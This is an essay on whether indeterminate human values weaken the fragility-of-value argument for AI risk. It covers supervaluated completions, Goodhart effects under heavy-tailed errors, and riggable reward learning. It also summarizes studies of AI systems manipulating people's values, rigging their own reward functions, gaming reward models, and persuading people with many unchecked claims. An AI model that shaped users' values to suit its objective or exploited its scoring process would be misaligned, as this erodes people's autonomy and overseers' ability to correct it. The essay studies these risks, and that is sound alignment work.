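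If all reflection converged on the same values, that would appeal to her because it would mean that, having thought as well as she could, she felt drawn to certain aims. She is already drawn to her own aims in that way, so losing them need not be a different kind of loss from missing the values on which all reflection converges, even if the second sounds much worse. Other people's disagreement should worry her insofar as it suggests that she has made a mistake. If there were moral facts, it often would suggest that, but without them she can expect other careful people to reach different aims and still keep her conviction.

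There is also some reason to think that *p* is low. According to Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, ethics has many "free parameters". Even people who agree that only pleasure matters still have to decide which sort of experience is best, and if anti-realism is true, there is little reason to expect different reflective procedures to reach the same conclusions. This gives the campaigner a reason to keep her convictions, but it changes nothing for someone who has none, since that person loses nothing by deferring. People in between can reflect in ways that settle their uncertainties while preserving the convictions they are sure of.

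The campaigner's position is the same if an AI does the extrapolating instead of a reflection procedure. Line 2 says that "humans" have no verdict on a novel option, which could mean that no individual has one or that individuals have conflicting ones. Humanity as a whole may have no verdict on whether to fill distant galaxies with bliss or leave them empty, but a classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian each have one, and either would lose something if the AI acted on the other's view. So humanity's lack of a verdict doesn't mean that nobody has anything at stake.

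### Testing the premises

Line 2 is too broad even when everyone agrees, because a future is rarely new in every respect. Suppose an AI could create two populations of merged minds, one living in constant terror and the other not. People may have no verdict on whether merging is a good way to live, but nearly all of them would reject the terrified population. The missing verdict affects the comparison between merged and separate lives, but not every comparison that involves merged minds.

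Carlsmith makes a similar point about idealized values after suggesting that indeterminacy may not matter. His possible idealized selves might disagree about which incomprehensible concept deserves more weight, but none of the remotely plausible ones would want him to spend his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats, so for him these would still be mistakes. He compares the selves to people who can't agree on a voting procedure but all reject one that makes everyone lose horribly. The selves would also all reject a universe of paperclips.

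One objection to line 1 is that people have wishes about how someone fills a gap, as Carlsmith notes, even where no way of filling it is objectively correct. The residents of a town may not mind what is built on an empty lot and still object if the mayor's cousin decides alone. An AI could contradict such a wish without contradicting any verdict about the option it chose. A defender of line 1 can accept this, because a wish about procedure is also a human verdict, but line 2 then becomes harder to defend. It would require people to have no opinion about who decides whether to make merged minds, as well as no opinion about merged minds themselves.

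Line 4 overlooks the harm an AI can do by acting on an extrapolation. An AI that decides to make merged minds needs materials. If it dismantles the sun to get them, everyone on Earth freezes, and we can judge that bad without having a verdict on merged minds. A defender could answer that the AI's mistake is then about the value of people on Earth, and that its extrapolation about merged minds is not at fault. That's fair, but it means that having no verdict on an option tells us little about whether it is safe to let an AI pursue it.

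Not every effect of this kind is a determinate loss. Suppose the AI takes only an empty solar system that people might one day have settled. The merged minds then replace possible human lives, and to call this a loss we would have to compare the two, which we have supposed people can't do. The argument is stronger here than in the case of the sun.

Even if all the premises held for some pair of futures, it would not follow that nothing is at stake, as most people would understand that phrase. Saying that two futures are on the same footing is itself a verdict, and people lack that verdict too if the comparison is indeterminate. If some admissible completions put future A far ahead of future B and others put B far ahead, the AI's choice matters a great deal on every one of these rankings, although they disagree about which choice is good. If people also have a settled verdict that A and B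 are not equally good, then no admissible completion makes the choice unimportant.

The defender can reply that a stake of this sort is useless, because nobody could use it to choose between A and B, and nobody could later show that the AI had chosen badly. This seems right, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that neither choice is determinately a loss. A person can accept that and still think the choice is momentous, much as someone may find it hard to say which of two careers is better but believe it matters which they choose.

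### The overreach problem

Line 2 needs an explanation of why we have no verdicts on novel options. The easiest one is Kripke's argument about "plus", applied to "good", but it proves too much. Every future case is new in the sense that matters to that argument. Next week's murder will have a date and a victim that no earlier murder had, and one can always invent a concept that agrees with all our past judgments of murder but makes an exception for this one. If that were enough to leave us without a verdict on merged minds, it would also leave us without one on next week's murder.

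If lack of precedent removed verdicts, it would also remove the verdict that human extinction is bad. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody has ever judged an actual case. An AI that killed everyone would then have contradicted no verdict, and the argument would imply that nothing was at stake there either. Few people would accept this, and someone who offers the argument as reassurance can't accept it, because telling people that one outcome is not worth fearing makes sense only if some other outcomes are. Carlsmith remarks that it doesn't take especially sophisticated philosophy to classify killing all humans as undesirable. A form of scepticism that requires more philosophy for that judgment than anyone could supply is mistaken somewhere.

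Anyone who relies on the survey experiments faces a milder version of this problem. If an answer that depends on the order of the questions expresses no verdict, then many Americans had no verdict on foreign reporters. If people have no verdict whenever a clipboard trick can get them to defend the opposite view, then many Swedes had none on email surveillance. By these standards, people would lack verdicts on ordinary politics as well as on a galaxy of engineered minds. But the statements in the Swedish experiment came from contested areas of morality and politics, and people's opposition to human extinction may be much more stable.

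The defender needs an explanation of missing verdicts that applies to merged minds but not to murder. Kripke's reply to his sceptic, which appeals to a community's practice, looks like the best candidate. If someone calls next week's murder acceptable, others will correct them, so there is a verdict on it even though the case is new. No such practice covers merged minds yet, so the reply separates the two cases roughly as the defender wants.

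*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026), a paper on testing whether AI models have learned general rules, contrasts a speaker, whom an ongoing practice holds to a rule, with an AI model under test, which is checked only against a fixed record of judgments about fixed cases. The difference affects how many verdicts seem to be missing. Someone who looks only at the data an AI learned from will find that it doesn't strictly determine any new case, but living people can still object to an answer that the data allows.

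Extinction is a harder case for the community view than murder, because no community has practice judging the extinction of its own species. But an AI that killed everyone would kill more than eight billion people, and existing practice condemns each of those killings, so the verdict on the whole event can rest on them. A peaceful extinction, in which everyone chose not to have children, would be different. If that would be bad, it would be mostly because there would be no later generations, and thoughtful people disagree about whether it is bad for people never to exist. So someone who uses the community view to dismiss verdicts on strange futures can still condemn an AI that kills everyone, but may have to give up the claim that the unborn generations are part of what we would lose. That would be a major concession for people who think those generations are most of what is at stake in extinction.

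### When the argument succeeds

The argument does apply to some choices. Suppose an AI is choosing between two ways of arranging the matter in a galaxy that no one will ever visit. Neither arrangement harms anybody or uses up anything people would rather keep. The verdict on them is indeterminate, so more facts and reflection would not supply one. Nobody objects to the AI making the choice or to how it does so. And whatever explains the missing verdict here doesn't also undermine verdicts on familiar matters such as murder.

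Under these conditions, the AI can pick either arrangement without a determinate loss to anyone, and a critic who says it extrapolated human values wrongly can't identify the error. If people also judge that neither arrangement is better, the stronger claim that nothing is at stake is also plausible.

But an AI could reliably keep to such cases only if it already knew what verdicts people have and cared enough about them to notice when a question has none. The fragility argument concerns an AI whose values are slightly wrong, and that AI might treat a question as open when people have a firm answer to it.

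## What can still go wrong when some verdicts are missing

Suppose an AI knows every verdict people have, and these verdicts leave many questions about the far future open. Several admissible completions then fit everything people determinately think, and no single extrapolation is determinately right. An extrapolation can still be determinately wrong, so this indeterminacy does not remove the standard that the third step of the fragility argument needs. A small example shows why.

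### Five futures and two completions

Let there be only two admissible completions, U1 and U2, and five futures that the AI can bring about.

| Future | Score on U1 | Score on U2 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar flourishing | 100 | 100 |
| Agreed improvement | 200 | 200 |
| Novel future B | 1000 | 0 |
| Novel future C | 0 | 1000 |
| Paperclips | 0 | 0 |

In familiar flourishing, people live well in ways we would recognize. The agreed improvement is a better version of this, perhaps with less disease. B and C are strange, and each is magnificent on one completion and worthless on the other.

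A comparison is determinate when it comes out the same in both columns. Decision theorists use this rule for people with incomplete preferences. In the version that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) discusses, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every utility function in a set scores it at least as high. Philosophers of vagueness have a parallel idea, supervaluation, which John Broome applies to colors in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*. Some colors are definitely redder than a given color, some definitely aren't, and some are borderline. On this account, "redder than this color" stands for several sharp properties, its *sharpenings*, which draw the line in different places. A statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. U1 and U2 are like two sharpenings of "better".

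Five futures make ten pairs. Three pairs are determinate: the agreed improvement is better than familiar flourishing, and both are better than paperclips. Five pairs, B against C and each of these against the two familiar futures, are open because the columns rank them in opposite orders. The last two pairs compare paperclips with B and with C. Paperclips score the same as B on U2 and lower on U1, so they are determinately no better than B, but on a strict reading they aren't determinately worse.

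An AI that builds paperclips has made a mistake whether we use U1 or U2, because the agreed improvement scores 200 points higher under both. An AI that stops at familiar flourishing has made a smaller mistake of the same kind. No future is determinately best, but none is determinately better than the agreed improvement, B, or C. Which of these three the AI should build depends on the rule for choosing under indeterminacy.

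However, an AI that builds B avoids determinate mistakes but still does as badly as a paperclip maximizer on one of the two ways of completing our values. B scores 0 on U2, the same as paperclips, and its score of 1000 on the other completion doesn't cancel this.

The agreed improvement falls 800 points short of the best available future on U1, and 800 short of the best on U2. It is therefore determinate that the AI could have done much better, yet no particular future would determinately have been better. The result is better than life today, but on both completions the AI lost four fifths of the achievable value.

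These comparisons use only the order of the scores within each column, so multiplying every U2 score by a million would not change any of the ten results. The size of the scores matters once someone adds or averages across columns, which requires a common scale that human verdicts may not provide.

An AI that learns from human choices may never discover that there are two columns. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the usual way of collecting preference data makes people pick one of two alternatives, with no option to call them incomparable. Suppose raters have no verdict on how B compares with familiar flourishing or with the agreed improvement, and choose at random when asked. They will pick B half the time in both comparisons, but they will always pick the agreed improvement over familiar flourishing. Giving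 each future a single score can't fit all three patterns. A system that assigns such scores anyway will treat the misfit as noise, so sensible raters will look partly irrational.

### Counting the futures that are not wrong

Yudkowsky's lottery-ticket comparison relies on the target being small, and indeterminacy can change the target's size. Suppose there are 1,000 admissible completions, and on each of them a non-overlapping billionth of all possible futures comes close to the best. Then one millionth of futures are near-best on at least one completion, and none are near-best on every completion.

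If the AI only has to come close to the best on at least one completion, its target is a thousand times larger but still excludes 999,999 of every million futures. If it has to come close to the best on every completion, no future qualifies. Picking out one billionth of the possibilities takes about 30 yes-or-no answers, and picking out one millionth takes about 20. Having a thousand completions therefore reduces the number of answers needed by about ten, however small each separate target is.

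The number of completions matters less than how much their highest-ranked futures differ. A defender of low stakes can object that there may be vastly more than 1,000 completions, since any ranking that agrees with our verdicts counts as one. But it would take 500 million targets with no overlap to cover half of all possible futures. Most possible arrangements of matter are lifeless dust or gas, and people do seem to judge that a universe of dust is worth next to nothing. Every admissible completion has to agree with that verdict, so even infinitely many completions could all have their best futures in the same tiny fraction of possibilities. Someone who denies that we have even this verdict can make the target as large as they like, but will find it hard to keep the verdict on extinction.

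The assumption that the targets never overlap is extreme. With complete overlap, both shares would be a billionth, and indeterminacy would make no difference. How much the targets overlap depends on how close to the best a future has to come. In the table, if a future needs 90 percent of the top score to pass, only B passes on U1 and only C on U2. If it needs 20 percent, the agreed improvement passes on both. People with modest hopes for the future may therefore share a target even if people who want the best possible future do not.

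None of these shares is a probability. An arrangement that is rare among all possible ones can be common if people aim at it, as Forethought's aircraft example shows. The count can also mislead when nobody is aiming. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a world where the vast majority of outcomes are worth about nothing, yet random behavior is safe. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world much as it was. A superintelligent robot that maximizes whatever score an untrained network assigns to the images it sees may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. Only the second robot produces anything like a random draw from all possible futures.

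Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause catastrophe unless its designer supplies a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants. Scarce good outcomes are already part of the setting they have in mind, so the theorem can't be evidence that good outcomes are scarce. But it does suggest why needing ten fewer yes-or-no answers would help little if the full specification ran to billions.

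Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* how accurate training would have to be to rule out disaster. In their simplest model, the world has finitely many states, and researchers can guarantee that the AI's scores differ from human scores on at most a given share of them. The paper calls an AI's values catastrophic if strong optimization for those values is certain to drive human value to its minimum. If people regard some states as perfect and human scores have at least three distinct levels, an AI that meets the guarantee can have catastrophic values exactly when the permitted errors are enough to cover every perfect state and one more. The AI has to be wrong about every perfect state and also mistake the worst state for the best one.

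This gives another way to measure how much indeterminacy helps. If we treat every future that is near-best on some completion as perfect, the tolerable error rate in the example rises from about a billionth to about a millionth, which is still a strict standard for a training process. However, the theorem shows only that catastrophic values could pass the test, and Cross and colleagues stress that they have not shown such values to be likely. Estimating that probability would require knowing which values training tends to produce. The natural guess that training favors simple values does not settle this, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the values. They note that a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any given function as large or as small as one likes.

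### Optimizing for one completion

Completions might be less opposed than the columns for B and C, agreeing fairly well across most futures and differing only in detail. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* shows data in which arm strength and grip strength are strongly correlated. The person with the strongest arm is near the top in grip strength, but a couple of people clearly beat him.

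We can estimate the loss from this difference with a simple model. Suppose an AI chooses among a million independently drawn futures, whose scores on U1 and U2 each follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1), with a correlation of 0.5. If the AI picks the best future by U1, that future scores about 4.86 on U1 on average. Because the correlation is 0.5, its expected score on U2 is half as much, or about 2.43.

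If the AI instead picks the future with the highest average of the two scores, it scores higher on U2 and slightly lower on U1. The average has a variance of (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) / 4 = 0.75, so its standard deviation is about 0.866, and the best of a million averages is about 0.866 × 4.86 = 4.21. The two completions are symmetric in the model, so the expected score on each is also about 4.21.

Someone whose values match U2 has reason to care which of these the AI does. When the AI follows U1, she gets 2.43, half of the 4.86 she could have had. That still beats more than 99 percent of the options, and the chosen future has only about a 0.3 percent chance of being below average on U2. With a trillion options instead of a million, the best future by U1 would score about 7.1 on U1 and 3.6 on U2, so her score would rise even as she fell further behind her own optimum. For a catastrophe to happen,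 her score would have to stay near the average or fall below it while the AI's own score climbed.

We can see why this doesn't happen by splitting each score into a shared part and a private part, U1 = S + D1 and U2 = S + D2, where S, D1 and D2 are independent normal variables, each with a variance of 0.5. This gives the same correlation as before. A future can reach 4.86 on U1 through a large S, a large D1, or moderately large values of both. In a normal distribution, extreme values become rare so fast that one huge deviation is much less likely than two moderate ones. The winning future therefore has an S and a D1 of about 2.43 each, and its S also adds to its score on U2.

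The result requires a positive correlation. With a correlation of zero, the AI's choice would be average on U2, and with a negative one it would usually be worse than average. Scores in the model are also relative to the average option, which may well be lifeless, so a score of 2.43 could mean a wonderful future or merely one with some life in it.

### When the disagreements have heavy tails

This changes if the private components occasionally take enormous values. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth and financial returns are standard examples. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually one of them is huge and the other is unremarkable.

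The results change if S stays normal with a variance of 0.5 but D1 and D2 have a heavy-tailed distribution with the same variance, such as a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. The correlation between U1 and U2 is still 0.5, so a modest sample of ordinary futures would look much as it did before. But the best of a million futures by U1 now typically scores around 50 on U1 and close to 0 on U2, because it is chosen for an extreme D1, which is almost no evidence about S. Picking the future with the best average no longer produces a compromise either. That future typically scores about 60 on one completion and about 0 on the other, like B or C in the table.

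*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of this for AI systems that optimize an imperfect measure. It treats the measured reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as options are selected for ever higher measured reward, their expected utility returns to what it was without selection. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, and utility has no upper limit, expected utility grows without bound instead. The paper also shows that a common safeguard, a penalty for straying from the original model's behavior, doesn't prevent the first outcome, because a policy can obtain an arbitrarily high reward from very rare actions while hardly straying at all.

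El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. When the error is normally distributed, the correlation between measure and goal fades extremely slowly as one selects harder. When the error follows a power law, which has a very heavy tail, and the goal is bounded, the goal first improves and then drops back to its starting level. Their rule of thumb for heavy-tailed cases is that if the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting more strictly than the top 49 percent of options can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

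More recently, *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the cases between these extremes. It studies *best-of-N* selection, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one rated highest by a reward model, a program that scores answers. It assumes that true quality is bounded and that the reward model's errors are independent of it. As N grows, quality keeps improving toward its maximum if the errors are normally distributed, levels off above the average if they have exponential tails, and returns to the average if they are heavy-tailed.

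In a simulation with only slightly heavy tails, quality was still rising at 512 samples, although the paper's theory implies that it must eventually fall. Selecting the best of N options mainly tests how the scoring rule behaves in the top 1/N of options, so a defect confined to the top billionth stays hidden until somebody searches about a billion. The paper therefore advises never extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers sampled. A superintelligence would search far beyond any sample on which people had compared its choices with their own verdicts.

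A search can also fail when errors have light tails, because the spread of the errors can depend on quality. Gui and colleagues show that if normal errors have the largest spread among the worst options, a long enough search ends at those options and does worse than random choice. In one simulated failure, the scoring rule's rank accuracy was still 0.83. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for how many samples it takes for the best incorrect answer to score as high as the best correct one, if both kinds of answer have normal scores. If correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, it takes roughly e^12.5, or 270,000 samples. If the incorrect answers' standard deviation is 1.5, it takes only about seven.

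Kwa and colleagues add a case in which only options of middling quality have normally distributed errors, and all other options are scored accurately. Hard selection then tends to return a middling option, because an extreme score is far more likely to come from a large error on a middling option than from an option that good. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst construction, the errors have the thickest tails where the goal is lowest, and optimization makes the goal infinitely bad. The outcome therefore depends on how the errors vary with the goal as well as on how heavy their tails are, as *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also concludes.

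There is also some evidence against this concern. Kwa and colleagues used two reward models to score tens of thousands of text sequences, some random and some generated by a language model, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. Gui and colleagues studied learned reward models across five kinds of task and report that tail failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), best-of-n selection avoids the severe catastrophe that Kwa and colleagues found for penalized training, provided the rewards are "sub-Weibull", a class that includes some heavy-tailed distributions but not power laws. That result limits how high the measured reward can climb, but it doesn't imply that true quality stays high. For some distributions in the same class, Gui and colleagues' theory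 predicts that quality returns to the average.

These findings all concern errors in a score, whereas D1 is a difference between two admissible completions, neither of which is in error. The theorems still apply to D1, since they only need two quantities that add up to the one the AI optimizes, but the measurements don't carry over. Nobody has sampled a million possible futures and scored them on rival completions of human values, and a reward model's scores for short texts are very weak evidence of how the scores for those futures would be distributed.

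One reason to expect heavy tails is that on some completions value increases in proportion to the number of happy minds. A galaxy full of them would then score billions of times more than Earth, while another admissible completion might count most of those minds as near-copies that add little. Enormous private scores are impossible if every admissible completion caps value at a level not far above what familiar futures reach. People disagree about whether our verdicts imply such a cap.

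### Completions that differ only in their trade-offs

Perhaps all admissible completions value the same things, such as happiness, knowledge and freedom, and differ only in how they weigh them against each other. Cross and colleagues model an AI of this kind, which values every attribute that humans value and prefers more of each, but may weigh them differently. Such an AI always aims for the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible outcomes in which no attribute can be increased without reducing another. Any point on the frontier is where some set of weights would lead an AI, so how well humans fare in the worst case depends on which point is worst by human values.

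How much humans lose depends heavily on which outcomes are possible. In one of their examples, humans score an outcome as 2a + b and the AI scores it as a + 2b. Suppose a and b can't be negative and the possible outcomes fill a quarter of a circle of radius 1. The AI's favorite outcome then gives humans 80 percent of their maximum score. If instead a and b can add up to at most 1, the AI chooses a = 0 and b = 1, and humans get only 50 percent.

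Indeterminacy affects whether these losses are mistakes. If people have no verdict on whether a or b deserves the double weight, then both formulas are admissible completions and neither outcome is determinately worse than the other. But people usually have some verdicts about trade-offs, even when they can't name an exact exchange rate. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant whose AI manager values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With some weights, it serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. Restaurant owners may have no verdict between 80 good meals and 100 slightly worse ones, but nearly all would reject a plan to serve 300 meals that satisfy nobody. An AI that adopted that plan would be determinately wrong, even though it valued everything the owners value.

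### When the largest choices are the open ones

The models so far don't specify which questions human verdicts leave open. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, argues that these can be among the largest. If they were mostly small, like how matter is arranged in a galaxy that no one will visit, the gaps might not matter much. Armstrong calls a situation "morally underdefined" if it lies so far outside our moral experience that we aren't sure how to judge it. In many of his examples a wrong answer would be no great disaster, but it would be terrible in those that involve trading a huge potential good against a huge potential harm.

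Armstrong's main example is a technology that copies human minds into computers, but imperfectly. These emulations would end death and perhaps most suffering, and he asks what we would accept in return. The copies might have radically different personalities, or somebody might have subtly manipulated them. They might lose their own memories after a year and have to look up their past in stored images and videos. They might differ greatly from us in ways that seem good, but without anyone having had time to think through the consequences. He also asks whether we would accept a one percent higher risk of human extinction to avoid outcomes like these, and people have no ready answer to that either.

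Armstrong also mentions a smaller example from history. At the start of the American Civil War, the Constitution seemed to rule out secession but didn't settle whether the president could use force to prevent it. James Buchanan held that secession was illegal but that the federal government had no power to stop it. Abraham Lincoln claimed war powers and stopped it. Both were extending the same precedents to an undecided case, and the choice between their positions was one of the most important in the country's history.

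Armstrong's term covers both underdetermined and indeterminate verdicts, and some of his cases look underdetermined. In one, he worries that we might create an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, and only afterwards discover an argument against the moral theory that recommended it. That would be an ordinary mistake, since reflection would have given a verdict that we failed to reach in time. The emulation case is harder to treat as an ordinary mistake, because people who had read every argument might still have no answer about how much memory is worth giving up for immortality.

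Even if that verdict is indeterminate, the stakes remain large on each completion. Suppose that replacing humanity with imperfect emulations scores 1000 on U1, where the copies count as us, and −500 on U2, where they are impostors who have taken our place. Carrying on as we are scores 100 on both. No fact settles whether replacement is better than carrying on, but on U2 it is worse than a universe of paperclips. The emulations are a hard case, unlike Carlsmith's self-copying cellular automaton, because they have much of what we value but may lack something essential.

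The harder an AI optimizes, the more likely it also is to reach such cases. In the model with normal scores, the gap between U1 and U2 averages zero over all futures, but it averages 2.43 for the future that is best by U1, and with heavy tails it is around 50. Searching for the highest score on one completion therefore favors futures on which the completions disagree. Unless an AI has some reason to avoid them, it will tend to choose futures where our verdicts are missing and much depends on the answer.

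## How an AI could settle the open questions for us

Armstrong thinks that when our values leave a question open, an AI may be able to change us until we have an answer. Many of our opinions depend on contingent facts, such as which question an interviewer asked first in the survey about foreign reporters. Opinions about future issues will depend on such facts even more. Nobody today worries whether Richard the Lionheart neglected his feudal duties to the king of France, and Richard's contemporaries had no views on medical malpractice law. If contingent facts determine what people will come to value, an agent that can change those facts can choose those values. An AI that aims to satisfy human values could therefore choose the values by which people will judge it.

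Where people have no determinate verdict on an option, a manipulative AI can create one and then act on it. It has not led them away from a right answer, because there was none, and by the values they have afterwards it has done nothing wrong. If they had a determinate verdict, the AI could still confuse them about it or talk them out of it, but it would then be leading them away from the right answer.

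Telling the AI to ignore contingent facts would not help. Armstrong points out that without some process that turns such facts into values, an agent trying to maximize human values would have no basis for choosing what to do. Somebody has to choose that process, and the choice is not neutral. He gives the example of whether people's behavior when drunk reveals their true values. He thinks the answer depends on whether you want it to, and that people will probably be sober when they decide.

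### Why we care how the gaps are filled

People can care how someone settles an open question even when no answer is correct. Residents may object, for example, if the mayor's cousin decides alone what to build on an empty lot. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith thinks that in many such cases we don't understand well how we want the question settled, and that the way we want is probably complicated and specific to us. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Different ways of refining the same moral concepts may give different answers, and we may be attached to one way because it is ours.

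If this is right, teaching an AI to do ethics may be less like teaching it mathematics, where any intelligent species might reach the same methods, and more like raising it in a particular culture. Carlsmith argues that the AI must be both capable of the sort of philosophy humans would endorse on reflection and disposed to do that sort in particular. He expects capability to come eventually with general intelligence, so he worries more about disposition. A superintelligence might know exactly how we would extend our idea of fairness and still extend it differently.

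We may reasonably care about a method that we can't describe. Native speakers notice an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks, and people might similarly recognize when an AI's moral reasoning goes somewhere they would not have taken it. That recognition may fail for options far from anything familiar. Carlsmith also accepts that different humans might extend the same values in different ways. "Our way" would then mean the way of some particular person or group, and there may not always be one human method for the AI to get wrong.

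### An agent that can choose its own goal

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study a simple mathematical version of the manipulation problem. Their agent learns its reward function, the rule that scores its results, while already acting to score well.

In the running example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent, and whichever career that parent names becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed in, so a child with the banking goal scores 10 and a child with the medical goal scores 1.

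Suppose the child knows that the parents agree but not which career they favor. Asking either of them then reveals something that was already true. A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if it always works like this. Formally, the possible environments μ must each fix a probability for every reward function R, and the agent's beliefs after a history h of actions and observations must follow from what h reveals about the environment:

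P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), summed over all possible environments μ.

The agent's actions can change what it knows about the environment, and so what it believes about its goal, but not the goal itself.

Now suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". By choosing whom to ask, the child chooses its own goal. The process is *riggable*, which means the agent's actions affect which reward function it can expect to end up with. Suppose also that the child loses one point for asking its mother, whichever goal it has.

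| Action | Score by the banking goal | Score by the medical goal | Goal the child ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask mother | 9 | 0 | Banking |
| Ask father | 10 | 1 | Medicine |

Asking the father is better by both goals. But a child who asks him will end up with the medical goal and score 1, while a child who asks the mother will end up with the banking goal and score 9. The child therefore asks the mother, and is certain to score one point lower by both goals than if it had asked the father.

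Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is never riggable, and that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes this kind of certain sacrifice. For any riggable process, one can relabel the reward functions so that the best policy does make one.

An unriggable process can still go wrong. Suppose a coin flip decides which color an agent plays in a chess game, and its goal is for that color to win. Before the flip, the agent can reverse its goal while keeping its color. Its goal has a 50 percent chance of being a white victory either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse its goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. In theory, a partial remedy is to construct an uninfluenceable process that has the same expected reward function and leads to the same best behavior. This is possible for any unriggable process, but it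 usually requires a larger set of possible environments.

The paper also proposes a way of making any learning process uninfluenceable. The agent pursues the goal that people *would have* written down if nobody had switched it on, rather than the goal they will write down in an hour. It can still write its own note, but doing so gives it no information about what people would have written. In a small grid simulation, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent avoided asking either of them and went for the banker's money, which scored −0.1 by the correct goal. The counterfactual agent went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

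This method requires designers to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running. So the ability to correct an AI's goals seems like a safety feature, but it also gives the AI a correction process to manipulate.

Indeterminacy also makes an uninfluenceable process harder to design. In such a process, the facts about the environment have to determine the goal, or at least its probability. If a human verdict is indeterminate, the facts about humans don't do this, so the designers have to add something that does. In the simulations, they chose a default in which the agent walks to the mother, so her word was correct even when the father disagreed. For human values, the default might be whatever people would have come to think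 without the AI. The AI then wouldn't choose the answer, but the answer would depend on the accidents that would have shaped opinion in its absence.

### When people really do change

A person's values can also change while an AI is helping them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this by letting the person's reward function depend on their cognitive state, which includes whatever affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. An AI *influences* the person if it changes the probabilities of how these states evolve, compared with doing nothing. An objective gives the AI an *incentive* to influence the person if every best policy for that objective influences them.

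In their example, Bob has no interest in conspiracy theories and would score being shown one at −100. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at 100. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, and doing nothing scores 0. Showing him conspiracy theories for one step gives a total of −100, for two steps 0, and for three steps 100, so an AI that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

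Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the person has two possible states and one action moves them permanently from the original state to the new one. If the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it, an AI that maximizes moment-by-moment scores will make the change, provided it plans far enough ahead. The AI gives up score once to convert the person and gains at every later step. The theorem assumes a finite setting in which each action has a predictable result.

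Shortening how far ahead the AI plans removes some of these incentives but can create others. A recommendation system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because it doesn't account for the disappointment that later drives users away.

The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds a flaw in each. If the AI judges by the values Bob starts with, and he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one and convert him back if he recovers by chance. Periodic retraining might not help, since Bob may ask the AI to carry on once it has influenced him. If it judges by the values he ends up with, it has every reason to convert him to conspiracy theories. The most cautious objective allows only policies that Bob would rate at least as highly as doing nothing in every state he could reach. This resembles the test for a determinate comparison, except that it also counts opinions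 Bob would hold only if manipulated. In his case, it permits little besides doing nothing.

These are toy examples, and they prove only that such failures can happen. More importantly, Carroll and colleagues observe that the same scores also fit a story in which the influence seems good. The −100 could be a beginner's dislike of practicing the piano, and the 100 an accomplished player's pleasure in it. The mathematics does not distinguish a good teacher from an indoctrinator, so we need some other account of which influence is objectionable.

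### How easily AI systems change people's answers

The models assume that the AI can change people. Researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions tested this in four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

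In the first experiment, the human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid preparation and the chance of a £1,000 prize. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practiced against the same AI and saw what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

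The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups, the number of claims strongly predicted how far opinions moved. Accuracy seemed to matter little. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of its claims were false.

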